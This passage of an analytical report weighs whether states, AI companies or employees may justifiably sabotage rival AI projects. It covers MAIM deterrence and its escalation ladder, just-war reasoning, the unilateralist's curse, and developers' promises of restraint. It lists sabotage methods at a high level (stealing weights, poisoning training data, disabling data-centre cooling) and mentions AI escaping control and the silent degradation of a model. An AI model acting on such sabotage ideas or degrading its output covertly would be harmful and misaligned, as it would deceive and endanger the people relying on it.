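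The state would have a range of measures available, and Hendrycks and his colleagues arrange them as a ladder.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, hacking its staff's phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, using insiders to corrupt training data, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling cooling systems or nearby power plants |
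| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power supply |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because the lower steps would usually be enough. Their precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's equipment for enriching uranium.

For this to deter anyone, each state has to know enough about its rival's work to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot business. It also needs a reliable way to disable the rival's project, and the rival has to know that the state can and would use it. Finally, the project must remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that it will, because a huge underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies or disloyal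 staff could still sabotage it.

Covert sabotage fits awkwardly into this scheme. Training results are so unpredictable that, as the paper points out, an attack could easily pass for bad luck. This protects the attacker, but a government that blames bad luck learns nothing about its rival's resolve. The sabotage can therefore delay a project without discouraging anyone from starting another.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states must work to keep deterrence stable. It recommends that they tell one another which acts belong on which step of the escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Better cyberweapons would reduce the need for missile strikes, and putting data centres far from cities would save lives if such strikes happened anyway. Controls on chip smuggling would keep the means of building dangerous systems away from governments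 or groups that deterrence might not restrain.

States would also agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, and would let inspectors confirm that a site was only running consumer services. Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets. They also mention off-switches that several states would control together. They intend the standoff to last for some years, until states can verify one another's conduct well enough to develop more capable systems safely.

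### Would the threat work?

The proposal drew detailed criticism, much of it from RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to several of the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state could approach superintelligence without taking any single step that justified attacking it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this a salami-slicing problem. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large fleet of AI systems doing research without human involvement would be a clear enough line. They add that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. For example, nobody has tested which cyberattacks on the power grid would provoke an American nuclear response, even though American generals have never specified this.

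The point about vagueness is fair, but the proposed line is less clear than it sounds. METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times suggests that automation happens gradually. It is unclear whether the recursion has started if humans still approve one experiment in a hundred. Timing matters too, because David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years.

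Rivals might not notice that a developer has crossed the line. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes this its main objection to MAIM, and Wildeford and Delaney note that developers could spread training across many sites or hide it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not improve anyone's intelligence about rivals, but errors in that intelligence do more harm under a policy of attacking on the basis of it than under a policy of waiting.

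Even with perfect information, an attack might fail, because a developer could rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. The RAND analyst Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay restating a critique he wrote with two colleagues, that the threat lacks credibility because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest projects need enormous buildings that give off a lot of heat, that most laboratories have lax security, and that hardening everything would slow a developer down badly. Their reply is strongest while training stays concentrated in a few large sites.

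The RAND critics also doubt that sabotage costs its victim enough to deter it. If a state gives up its project, it loses the project, which is also what happens if a rival wrecks it, so it might as well try. A simple model shows how much force this has. Let *G* be what a state would gain by winning the race, *L* its extra loss if rivals wreck the project, and *A* the value of a slower programme that they would tolerate. If the attack succeeds with probability *m*, racing is worth (1 − *m*)*G* − *mL* on average, so the threat deters when

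*m* > (*G* − *A*) / (*G* + *L*).

If *A* and *L* are both zero, as the objection assumes, a threat of sabotage won't deter the state unless the sabotage is certain to succeed. If *G* = 100, *L* = 25 and *A* is still zero, sabotage must have more than an 80% chance of success. If the state could instead pursue a slower programme worth 50 (*A* = 50), the threshold falls to 40%. These values are invented, but they support Hendrycks and Khoja's argument for aiming threats at especially risky methods instead of at AI development in general, because a threat works much better if the rival has an acceptable alternative.

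The most serious objection is the danger of escalation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could not be sure that even a limited strike on an American project would stay limited. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's research for signs that it had to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would have these fears anyway, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections make panic less likely. Such agreements do make panic less likely, but they are also the hardest parts of the proposal to achieve between governments that distrust each other. A state that adopted the threats without the agreements could easily end up in the balance that Mazarr describes.

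Finally, the comparison with nuclear deterrence may mislead. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD effective. They judge that MAIM lacks four, including clear lines and reliable attribution, and that the other three are uncertain. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, also finds that the proposal falls short of the usual conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard because MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. They argue that this works even if the victim never learns who stopped the project, and compare MAIM to American efforts to prevent Iran from building a nuclear weapon.

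This answers the checklist but makes the nuclear comparison much less reassuring. Mazarr argues that the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on states being ready to strike first. Iran is also a poor guide to how China or the United States would respond to an attack, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### What states will do and what they should do

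Hendrycks and his colleagues predict that states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and they recommend that states preserve their ability to do so. These two claims are easy to confuse, but either could be right even if the other is wrong.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, using the United States as the leader and China as the challenger:

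1. China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70% likely).
2. If so, China delays American development by at least six months through sabotage (60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, and adding just ten percentage points to each would raise the result to 39%. The steps also affect one another, as Delaney acknowledges. China is less likely to attack if it expects America to fight back.

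Whether states should want this outcome depends on how they weigh the risk of war against the danger from AI. Delaney compares a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American victory in the race. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably escape control unless development slows may accept some risk of war to gain time, but someone who thinks that risk is large, or the danger from AI small, will not. This disagreement affects decisions about data centres, since supporters of MAIM have a reason not to give them the strongest possible security, while its opponents have a reason to harden and disperse them.

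Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and make their infrastructure and societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience rather than trying to slow American progress. Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment will give one country complete dominance. If he is wrong and recursive self-improvement gives one side a sudden lead, promises of restraint will be much harder to keep.

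The moral dispute is largely about what each state was entitled to before any threat was made. The RAND critics called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the pursuit of total dominance instead, and that sabotaging such a bid is self-defence. A threat to wreck a state's AI project makes that state worse off than it is entitled to be if it may build whatever AI it likes on its own territory. But if its rivals are entitled not to live at its mercy, or not to share the risk of its losing control of its AI, the threat only enforces a limit that already applied.

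Current norms support the critics, because nearly everyone treats training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect those norms to change as governments come to understand the danger. But, as in Nozick's example of the slave owner, neither present nor future norms settle what anyone is entitled to.

A state probably isn't entitled to run an AI project that exposes everyone else to a serious risk of catastrophe, whoever owns the data centre. A state that accepts the same limit for itself can therefore reasonably claim that a threat aimed narrowly at such a project is defensive. The claim is much weaker if the threatening state is racing too and simply wants to keep its lead. Each state would judge for itself which description fits, so Kant's doubts about attacking a neighbour that has only grown stronger also apply. Under MAIM, a project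 becomes a target as soon as any rival *believes* it poses an unacceptable risk, and a rival that is behind has obvious reasons to believe this about the leading project.

### Why a company can't adopt the policy

A developer afraid of a reckless competitor would struggle to make the same threat. MAIM depends on open warnings, and a company that publicly threatened to corrupt a rival's training run would risk prosecution. It could still try to sabotage the rival secretly, but that would deter nobody, so the case for doing it has to rest on the danger it prevents.

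Hendrycks and his colleagues also appeal to a state's fear for its survival. A company can't make the same appeal just because it is losing a race. Its staff may fear that a rival's system will kill them, but everyone else may fear that too, and a company has no public authority to act on their behalf.

Companies that took part in sabotage would also make the standoff less stable. Agreed escalation ladders require a small number of parties that can recognise one another's signals. If an American developer attacked a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might reasonably suspect Washington and retaliate against the United States. Hendrycks and his colleagues want only a few responsible governments to make these decisions because they worry about such misjudgments.

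A company can refuse to supply a rival it considers reckless, publish its conditions, and take evidence of danger to a government. It can also make its own work easier to inspect, so that foreign governments have less reason to fear it.

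## Can the danger of a rival's project justify sabotaging it?

A government may ignore a developer's evidence that a rival is reckless, or act on it too late. The developer's staff might then feel entitled to secretly sabotage the rival's project if they could, much as a passer-by may use force to stop a murder before the police arrive.

### Sabotage as defence of others

Suppose a company is about to train an AI system that it may be unable to control. Its safety staff have resigned over the plan, regulators have no power to stop it, and the company has rejected every appeal to wait. Engineers at another company could delay the training by a year without hurting anyone. If there is even a 1% chance that the system would kill ten million people, the expected death toll from going ahead is 100,000. The delay would make the company lose money and a year's work. The people at risk never agreed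 to the gamble and can't protect themselves.

This argument doesn't depend on the saboteur winning the race, and its supporters can answer the case for honesty. They can point out that most people think it is right to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, and that trust between developers is worth little if a disaster kills everyone who would have benefited from it.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years, cites the sabotage of heavy water production in occupied Norway during the Second World War as a precedent. The sabotage kept the material from Germany's nuclear programme. He thinks similar action against a reckless AI project might be better than a dangerous race, but he would not condone it today, or from anyone except a government.

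According to Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, philosophers generally agree on four conditions for justified self-defence. The defender must face an unjustified threat and have some reason to put his own interests before his target's, and the force must be both proportionate and necessary. Just-war theory adds a reasonable hope of success. A developer claiming to defend the public would therefore have to show roughly the following:

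- The rival's project is likely enough to cause grave harm.
- No less harmful response would do as well.
- The sabotage would prevent much more harm than it caused.
- It has a reasonable chance of working.
- Whoever took the lead afterwards would not be more dangerous.

### Testing the defence for a competitor

Just-war theorists distinguish pre-emptive war, which a state starts because an attack is imminent, from preventive war, which it starts before the enemy has any realistic plan of attack. Sabotaging a system that doesn't exist yet is closer to preventive war. *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (Dipert, 2006) calls preventive wars "hard cases" for traditional just-war theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *War* accepts that an early attack could in principle be a last resort, but warns that in practice people almost always overestimate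 what force will achieve and overlook its side effects, as in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Fear of a rival has misled thoughtful people before. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to believe that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

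If a rival's project is an unjustified threat to the public, a developer building similar systems may pose one too, and a third company could use the same argument to sabotage that developer. To justify sabotaging its rival, the developer would need evidence of a real difference between the projects, such as safety tests that it performs and its rival has abandoned. Greater confidence in its own engineers is not enough. If it can't show a difference, it should stop its own work before interfering with anyone else's.

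Sabotage can be proportionate without being necessary. To judge proportion, we compare an act with doing nothing about the threat, and to judge necessity, we compare it with every other option. Suppose a rival's project has an expected harm of 1,000 units. Sabotage has a 40% chance of preventing that harm but would cause 200 units of harm through retaliation, damaged products and lost trust, so it is better than doing nothing by an expected 200 units. Suppose also that giving the evidence to a government and the press has a 25% chance of success but would cause 10 units of harm. That is better than doing nothing by an expected 240 units, so the sabotage is unnecessary even though it is more likely to work.

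Unlike outsiders, a competitor can also slow its own development. If the rival is cutting corners because it is afraid of losing, an offer to pause together might remove its reason for hurrying. Saunders argues that developers should at least try negotiation, because it has few downsides compared with racing and can't succeed if nobody attempts it.

He also wants a wide margin for error when an action puts other people at serious risk. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harm would not be enough for him, though ten times might be. He wants independent reviewers to check the case as well. In the example, sabotage prevents only twice as much expected harm as it causes, and a developer would struggle to get an independent review of a plan it had to keep secret.

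Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, explains that a war with no reasonable hope of success is wrong because its destruction serves no purpose. Delaying a rival's project counts as success only if somebody uses the extra time well, perhaps to pass a law or to learn how to control the system. The rival might instead skip safety tests to catch up. Sabotage with a low chance of success could still be justified as the least bad option, but the developer would have to show that the alternatives were worse.

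Delaying one project also changes who is likely to finish first. Suppose the leader's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the leader falls behind, the saboteur, whose system carries a 15% risk, and a third developer, whose system carries a 30% risk, are equally likely to win. The average risk rises to 22.5%, so sabotage makes a catastrophe more likely unless the delay makes the remaining projects safer, even though the saboteur's system is safer than the leader's. The 15% is also probably the saboteur's own estimate, which may be too low.

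Profiting from sabotage does not by itself make it wrong, any more than a lifeguard's salary makes a rescue wrong. But the profit gives the developer a motive to err toward sabotage in all five judgments. Critics suspected this kind of bias in Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, which had a safety reason but also held back competitors. Saunders thinks people without a conflict of interest must take part in such decisions. A developer could also test its motives by asking whether it would still go ahead if it had to halt its own project for as long as it delayed its rival's.

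Even a developer that passed this test might lack the authority to act. Traditional just-war theorists reserve war mainly for states, while their critics reply that people may defend individual rights without a state's permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on war, permission matters partly because a government exposes its people to risk when it fights. A passer-by who stops a murder endangers few others, but a company that sabotaged a foreign laboratory could bring retaliation on a whole country it had never consulted. Lango's *Preventive Wars, Just War Principles, and the United Nations* goes further by considering preventive force from the standpoint of the United Nations instead of a single state.

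### Would an extreme danger remove the usual limits?

The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that Britain was justified in bombing German cities early in the Second World War, although the bombing deliberately killed civilians and was gravely wrong. He used Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for Britain's situation. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, identifies two tests in Walzer's account: the threat must be imminent, and it must be a moral catastrophe. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* lists three conditions for a state: it is the victim of aggression, it is about to lose, and defeat would bring extreme and widespread violations of human rights. Walzer thought that the later bombing, when Germany was no longer likely to win, was simply immoral.

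An AI system that might kill everyone would easily pass the test of catastrophe. Imminence is much harder to establish, because researchers disagree about when such a system could exist. But Walzer was asking when a state may deliberately kill innocent people. Delaying a training run need not kill anyone, and it interferes with the source of the danger. A developer could therefore fail Walzer's tests and still have a good defence under the five conditions. It would need something like a supreme emergency to justify a plan that sacrificed innocent people, for instance because hospitals relied on the rival's model.

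The philosopher C. A. J. Coady asked why only states should have this exemption. If they may claim it, he wrote, so might huge corporations on which many people's livelihoods depend. But he thought the idea was persuasive only because such emergencies are extremely rare, so he concluded that nobody should have the exemption. Primoratz accepts that Walzer favours states but thinks corporations may be different from peoples, whose members share a past, a future and a whole way of life. He would allow deliberate attacks on civilians only to prevent the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land. By that standard, a company could never invoke its own survival. It might still make a different claim from the one Coady raised, that it was acting for the people its rival endangered.

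Stephen Nathanson, another critic, feared that people would see a supreme emergency in any frightening crisis. Many Americans felt this way after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he thought Bin Laden's supporters probably felt the same about the United States. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether one's enemies could use the idea too. If they can, an American laboratory and a Chinese laboratory that fear each other's systems may both think they have permission to attack. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, replies to Walzer's critics that the exemption is very narrow. A narrow exemption is safer than a broad one, but each party still has to decide whether it applies.

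Brian Orend proposed treating such acts as wrong but excusable, because leaders who commit them are acting out of mortal terror. Primoratz answered that governments normally discuss these decisions in committees, which would exclude a member who was panicking. A company that planned a secret operation for weeks could hardly claim to have panicked either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Problem of Dirty Hands* adds that people who plead necessity should try to change the circumstances that forced them to act badly. A developer that had lobbied against regulation could not convincingly cite the lack of regulation as its reason for sabotage.

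### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer were unselfish, letting each decide for itself would probably lead to too much sabotage. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several parties can act alone, all of them want what is best for everyone, and each relies on its own imperfect estimate of what that is. The party that acts will tend to be the one that most overestimates the benefits. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

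Imagine five developers watching a sixth, whose project it would be a mistake to sabotage. Each of the five has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that sabotage is justified. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one commits sabotage. In general, if *N* parties each have a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one acts is

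1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

With ten developers instead of five, it would be 65%.

In the paper's model, each party's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each party has about a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With four parties, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50%.

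Real developers read much of the same research, so their judgments would not be independent. If all five always reached the same conclusion, the chance of mistaken sabotage would stay at 10%, so shared information could make the curse much weaker. Self-interest would make the curse worse. If the prospect of getting ahead doubled each developer's chance of error to 20%, the chance of mistaken sabotage under independent judgment would rise from 41% to 67%.

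The curse also applies to building dangerous systems. If several companies could build one, the most optimistic may go ahead while the others think it reckless. Sabotage doesn't solve this problem, because it lets the most pessimistic company veto a project even when the others think it should proceed. Bostrom and colleagues warn that parties who disagree may end up in a wasteful tug-of-war, and a race in which optimists built systems and pessimists wrecked them would be an example.

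### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, enough to cancel the bias. Such people could begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning. Competitors would find this difficult because they guard their research, and a developer couldn't discuss a secret attack widely without revealing it.

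A developer could also correct its judgment by considering why nobody else has acted. If the others have similar information and have all held back, its estimate is probably too high. In one of the paper's examples, a single party should act whenever its estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two parties and to 1 for each of four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* emphasises that the problem doesn't affect every kind of agent. But to make this correction, a developer needs to know roughly how many others are in the same position and how reliable their judgments are.

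The simplest remedy is to let somebody else decide. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen developer decide for all five would reduce the chance of mistaken sabotage in the earlier example from 41% to 10%. A majority vote would reduce it to less than 1%, because at least three of the five would have to make the same mistake. When a vote is impossible, each developer could imagine one and sabotage the project only if it expected a majority to agree.

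A vote among a developer's competitors would be a poor way to decide whether to sabotage it, because all the voters could gain. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone the decision affects. They point out that a vote among only those able to act may leave out people who chose not to develop the ability because they thought it wrong. They also recommend following existing laws and institutions where these would prevent the problem. That favours leaving sabotage to governments, but the problem would remain between countries, since the most alarmed government could still act alone.

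### When holding back is the mistake

The same caution can prevent action that is badly needed. Suppose sabotage is justified, but each of the five developers has only a 30% chance of recognising this. If each acts on its own judgment, there is an 83% chance that at least one will carry it out. If they follow a majority vote, the chance falls to 16%.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to those documents presumably thought that leaking them would do more harm than good, so they would have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often brought about progress and that the principle of conformity might not have improved history overall. But they reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures may once have made people too reluctant to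 act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to argue against the principle.

A company already has strong reasons not to sabotage anyone, including the risk of prosecution, so it may be too cautious even without a principle of conformity. This is less likely when the company expects to profit from the sabotage and nobody is likely to catch it.

Ellsberg's example also supports disclosure better than sabotage. He gave the public information it could judge for itself, and other people could correct him if he was wrong. A secret saboteur decides for everyone without giving anyone else a chance to object.

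### Should employees stop doing good work?

Employees can hinder a project more easily than its rivals can. After OpenAI's 2026 deal with the Pentagon, a writer on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, urged OpenAI's staff to stay in their jobs but stop doing good work. The post, *OpenAI employees*, argued that they risked little because other companies would hire them, and that their chief executive did not deserve their best efforts. Some of its suggestions amounted to doing only what the job required, while others involved pretending not to notice problems.

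Many readers objected, including some who thought OpenAI was dangerous. One suggested that employees had agreed to work in the company's interests and let their colleagues believe every day that they were on the same team. Another replied that employees had agreed to do certain work for pay, not to promote whatever the company wanted. That is a fair description of many jobs, but it doesn't excuse secretly damaging work that colleagues rely on.

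The harm would extend beyond OpenAI. A reader who had long considered the company destructive thought that everyone else would stop trusting an employee who betrayed it, because they would wonder whether they might be next. The employee might also find it harder to commit fully to later agreements. This reader thought it less bad to take a job intending to do it poorly than to join in good faith and turn against the employer later. People know that a stranger might be an impostor, but they don't expect betrayal from someone who has been honest for years.

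Defenders of the post replied that OpenAI had broken its side of the bargain first. They said it had promised to benefit humanity but then sought profit and worked for the military, so employees who had joined for the original mission had done their earlier work under false pretences. One defender compared covert resistance to retaliating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Another reader answered that people in a feud always feel that the other side keeps betraying them.

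A critic accepted that a prior breach could matter, but said that anyone calling for sabotage should give evidence of one. Otherwise, people could call for sabotage against any unpopular company. The post also accused Altman of wanting the government to be able to force companies to serve it, although he had publicly asked the Pentagon to offer Anthropic the same terms as OpenAI. Even if the breach was real, an employee who keeps drawing a salary has not ended the agreement.

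Loyal work can do harm too, as one defender pointed out, and being paid for it is no excuse. The reply was that this would be a hard moral problem if employees were trapped, but they can resign. The discussion therefore distinguished several ways of withdrawing support:

| Response | Does it deceive the employer? | What readers said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting | No | The decent choice for someone who no longer believes in the company |
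| Open protest | No | One critic of the post had protested outside OpenAI |
| Working to rule | Not necessarily | Probably justified if the employer is evil, according to one reader |
| Covert damage | Yes | Dubious at best, and for one reader conceivable only if the fate of the world were at stake |

Working to rule means doing only what the job strictly requires. It becomes deceptive if the employee claims to have done work he skipped.

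Readers also disagreed about whether covert resistance would help. One feared that weakening OpenAI would let Google or xAI win with a system that was no safer. Another thought it would slow the whole field and put less pressure on Google's laboratory to hurry. A third expected that only some employees would join in, which would make OpenAI's systems less safe without slowing them down. Damaging the company's safety research would be especially self-defeating because it could make the feared disaster more likely.

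The unilateralist's curse is much stronger for employees than for companies because there are so many more employees. If each of 1,000 employees had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly deciding to sabotage a project, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

Saunders thinks leaving is the safest default for employees who can't uphold their principles, and he resigned from OpenAI. He had planned to leave quietly, but he found that the company's exit agreements threatened to take away people's shares, worth millions, if they criticised it. OpenAI took steps to undo these agreements after they became public. Such agreements weaken the reply that employees can simply quit, because someone who leaves but can't afford to speak is no longer responsible for the work but has done little to protect anyone from it.

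## How have AI developers tried to earn one another's trust?

A developer has less reason to consider sabotage if it can believe what its rivals say about their plans. But a rival planning sabotage would give the same assurances as an honest one. AI developers have made several promises of restraint, and some are much more credible than others.

### What makes a promise believable

Even when no court will enforce a promise, people can believe it if it is hard to fake, if they can check it, or if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how a government might meet these conditions. In their scenario, the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to overwhelm any other country, and its rivals may attack first out of fear. The promises they consider would reassure those foreign governments, not competing companies. They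 present restraint as one alternative to living with mutual threats, and point out that Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, never considered whether a state could deliberately build such trust.

A government ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a loss only if it breaks its word, for example by making a public vow that it would be embarrassed to abandon. It incurs a sunk cost when it spends something it can't recover, whatever it does later. Suppose an aggressive government could gain 100 by dominating its rivals, and the loss in each case is 120.

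| | Government keeps its promise | Government breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Tied hands: pays 120 only for a breach** | 0 | −20 |
| **Sunk cost: pays 120 in advance** | −120 | −20 |

Tying its hands makes keeping the promise the better choice even for the aggressive government. The sunk cost doesn't change which choice is better, because the money is gone either way and breaking the promise still brings in 100.

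In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government will normally make the same promise as a peaceful one, because it would rather be believed than attacked. Other governments therefore can't tell from the promise which kind is making it. The promise can work only if breaking it would leave even an aggressive government worse off than keeping it.

Patell and Guest think this is especially difficult with very powerful AI, because the gains from dominance might far exceed any penalty and a dominant state might stop caring what others think of it. Intentions can also change, because governments get new leaders and power may change existing ones.

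Enormous gains are less of a problem for companies, which would still have to worry about courts and customers. Changing intentions may be a worse problem, since a company can sell itself to a competitor, as Cursor did, and its new owners may not feel bound by what the old ones said.

Penalties and inspections can partly replace each other. If outside inspectors raised the chance of catching a saboteur from 10% to 50%, a penalty one-fifth as large would deter sabotage just as well.

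### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

*Demonstrating Restraint* also describes more speculative mechanisms. One is escrow, in which a government hands something valuable to a third party that returns it only if the government keeps its promise. But the government could wait until it got its deposit back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead of money. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

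Another idea is the active shield, a weapon that can't be used to strike first. It would have to recognise an attack reliably, and both its owner and its owner's enemies would have reasons to fool it. A simpler lock, such as one that disables a missile when it crosses a border, only has to detect the missile's location. Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres if the owner attacks first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint from one party would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm could be disastrous if the penalty destroyed something important.

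Patell and Guest accept that governments are very unlikely to agree to such measures today. Companies could adopt some of them more easily, because they already use deposits, arbitrators and contracts with automatic penalties. A group of developers could each deposit money that an arbitrator would pay to any member that another sabotaged. To prevent silent degradation, a seller could give customers a tamper-proof record of which model answered each request and whether any filter altered its behaviour. But before paying out a deposit, the arbitrator would have to establish who had done what, which victims of sabotage often can't do.

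A promise doesn't have to be perfect to help. Patell and Guest note that foreign governments probably aren't certain that America will dominate them, so modest reassurance might be enough to stop them attacking. A developer in a trust dilemma probably isn't certain of its rivals' intentions either, so modest reassurance might also be enough to stop it sabotaging them.

### The promises developers have made

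The main promises and joint initiatives up to December 2026 vary widely in how well outsiders can check them.

| Promise or initiative | Who can check it | Cost of a breach | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's charter:** stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to success, and help it | In practice only OpenAI, which decides what qualifies | Embarrassment | No sign that OpenAI has applied it |
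| **Anthropic's pledge:** pause if its safeguards are inadequate | Mainly Anthropic | Embarrassment | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| **Frontier Model Forum:** share information about threats | The members | Perhaps losing the others' information | Extended to distillation in April 2026 |
| **"Pacing the Frontier" letter:** employees ask for an international slowdown | Not applicable, as it bound no company | None | Followed by Amodei's proposal in September |
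| **Embedded evaluators:** admit outsiders with the access of employees | The evaluators, within limits | A critical public report | Under way at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI |
| **White House accord:** internal controls and outside auditors | Auditors the companies engage | No legal penalty | Cited by both companies in their work with evaluators |

None of these measures, as publicly described, forbids one developer from sabotaging another. They mostly address safety, speed or threats from outside the group. That may be because developers think sabotage is too obviously wrong to need a promise, but Anthropic did not find silent degradation obviously wrong when it released Claude Fable 5.

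OpenAI's charter makes the most generous promise. It says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The promise would typically take effect when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A developer that trusted this promise would have much less reason to fear losing to a careful rival or to sabotage one.

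OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But as Felstead (2026) observes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, the charter doesn't define such a project or explain what counts as close. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-conscious developer, and by September 2026 some observers thought it was winning the race, yet OpenAI went on competing with it. Nobody can show that this broke the promise, because OpenAI can always say that Anthropic isn't close enough to AGI or careful enough.

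Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the change was meant to avoid slowing the company's development. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This was an assurance problem, because a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. Felstead finds the same fear in the parting words of a safety researcher who left OpenAI. The reason is respectable, but rivals also learned that Anthropic would withdraw a promise when competition made it inconvenient. Anthropic did at least withdraw it openly, which is better than keeping it in the policy and ignoring it.

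The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks less of its members. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they announced an agreement to share information, but very little is public about how it works. By April 2026 members were also using the forum to share information on distillation, after the copying campaigns that Anthropic had reported. A developer gives up little by sharing a warning about a common threat, and it benefits when others do the same. This may build habits of cooperation, but the cooperation is against outsiders, so it reveals little about how members would treat one another.

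A joint exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 required more trust, because each company tested the other's models for unsafe behaviour. They tested only models that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, in which employees petitioned for an international slowdown, showed developers that many of their rivals' staff shared their fears. That is useful to know in a trust dilemma, but the employees' signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

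### Amodei's proposal and the outside evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises his programme:

1. Anthropic gives independent evaluators the access of employees, whatever other companies do.
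2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where necessary.
3. Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate, which Amodei expected to be much harder.

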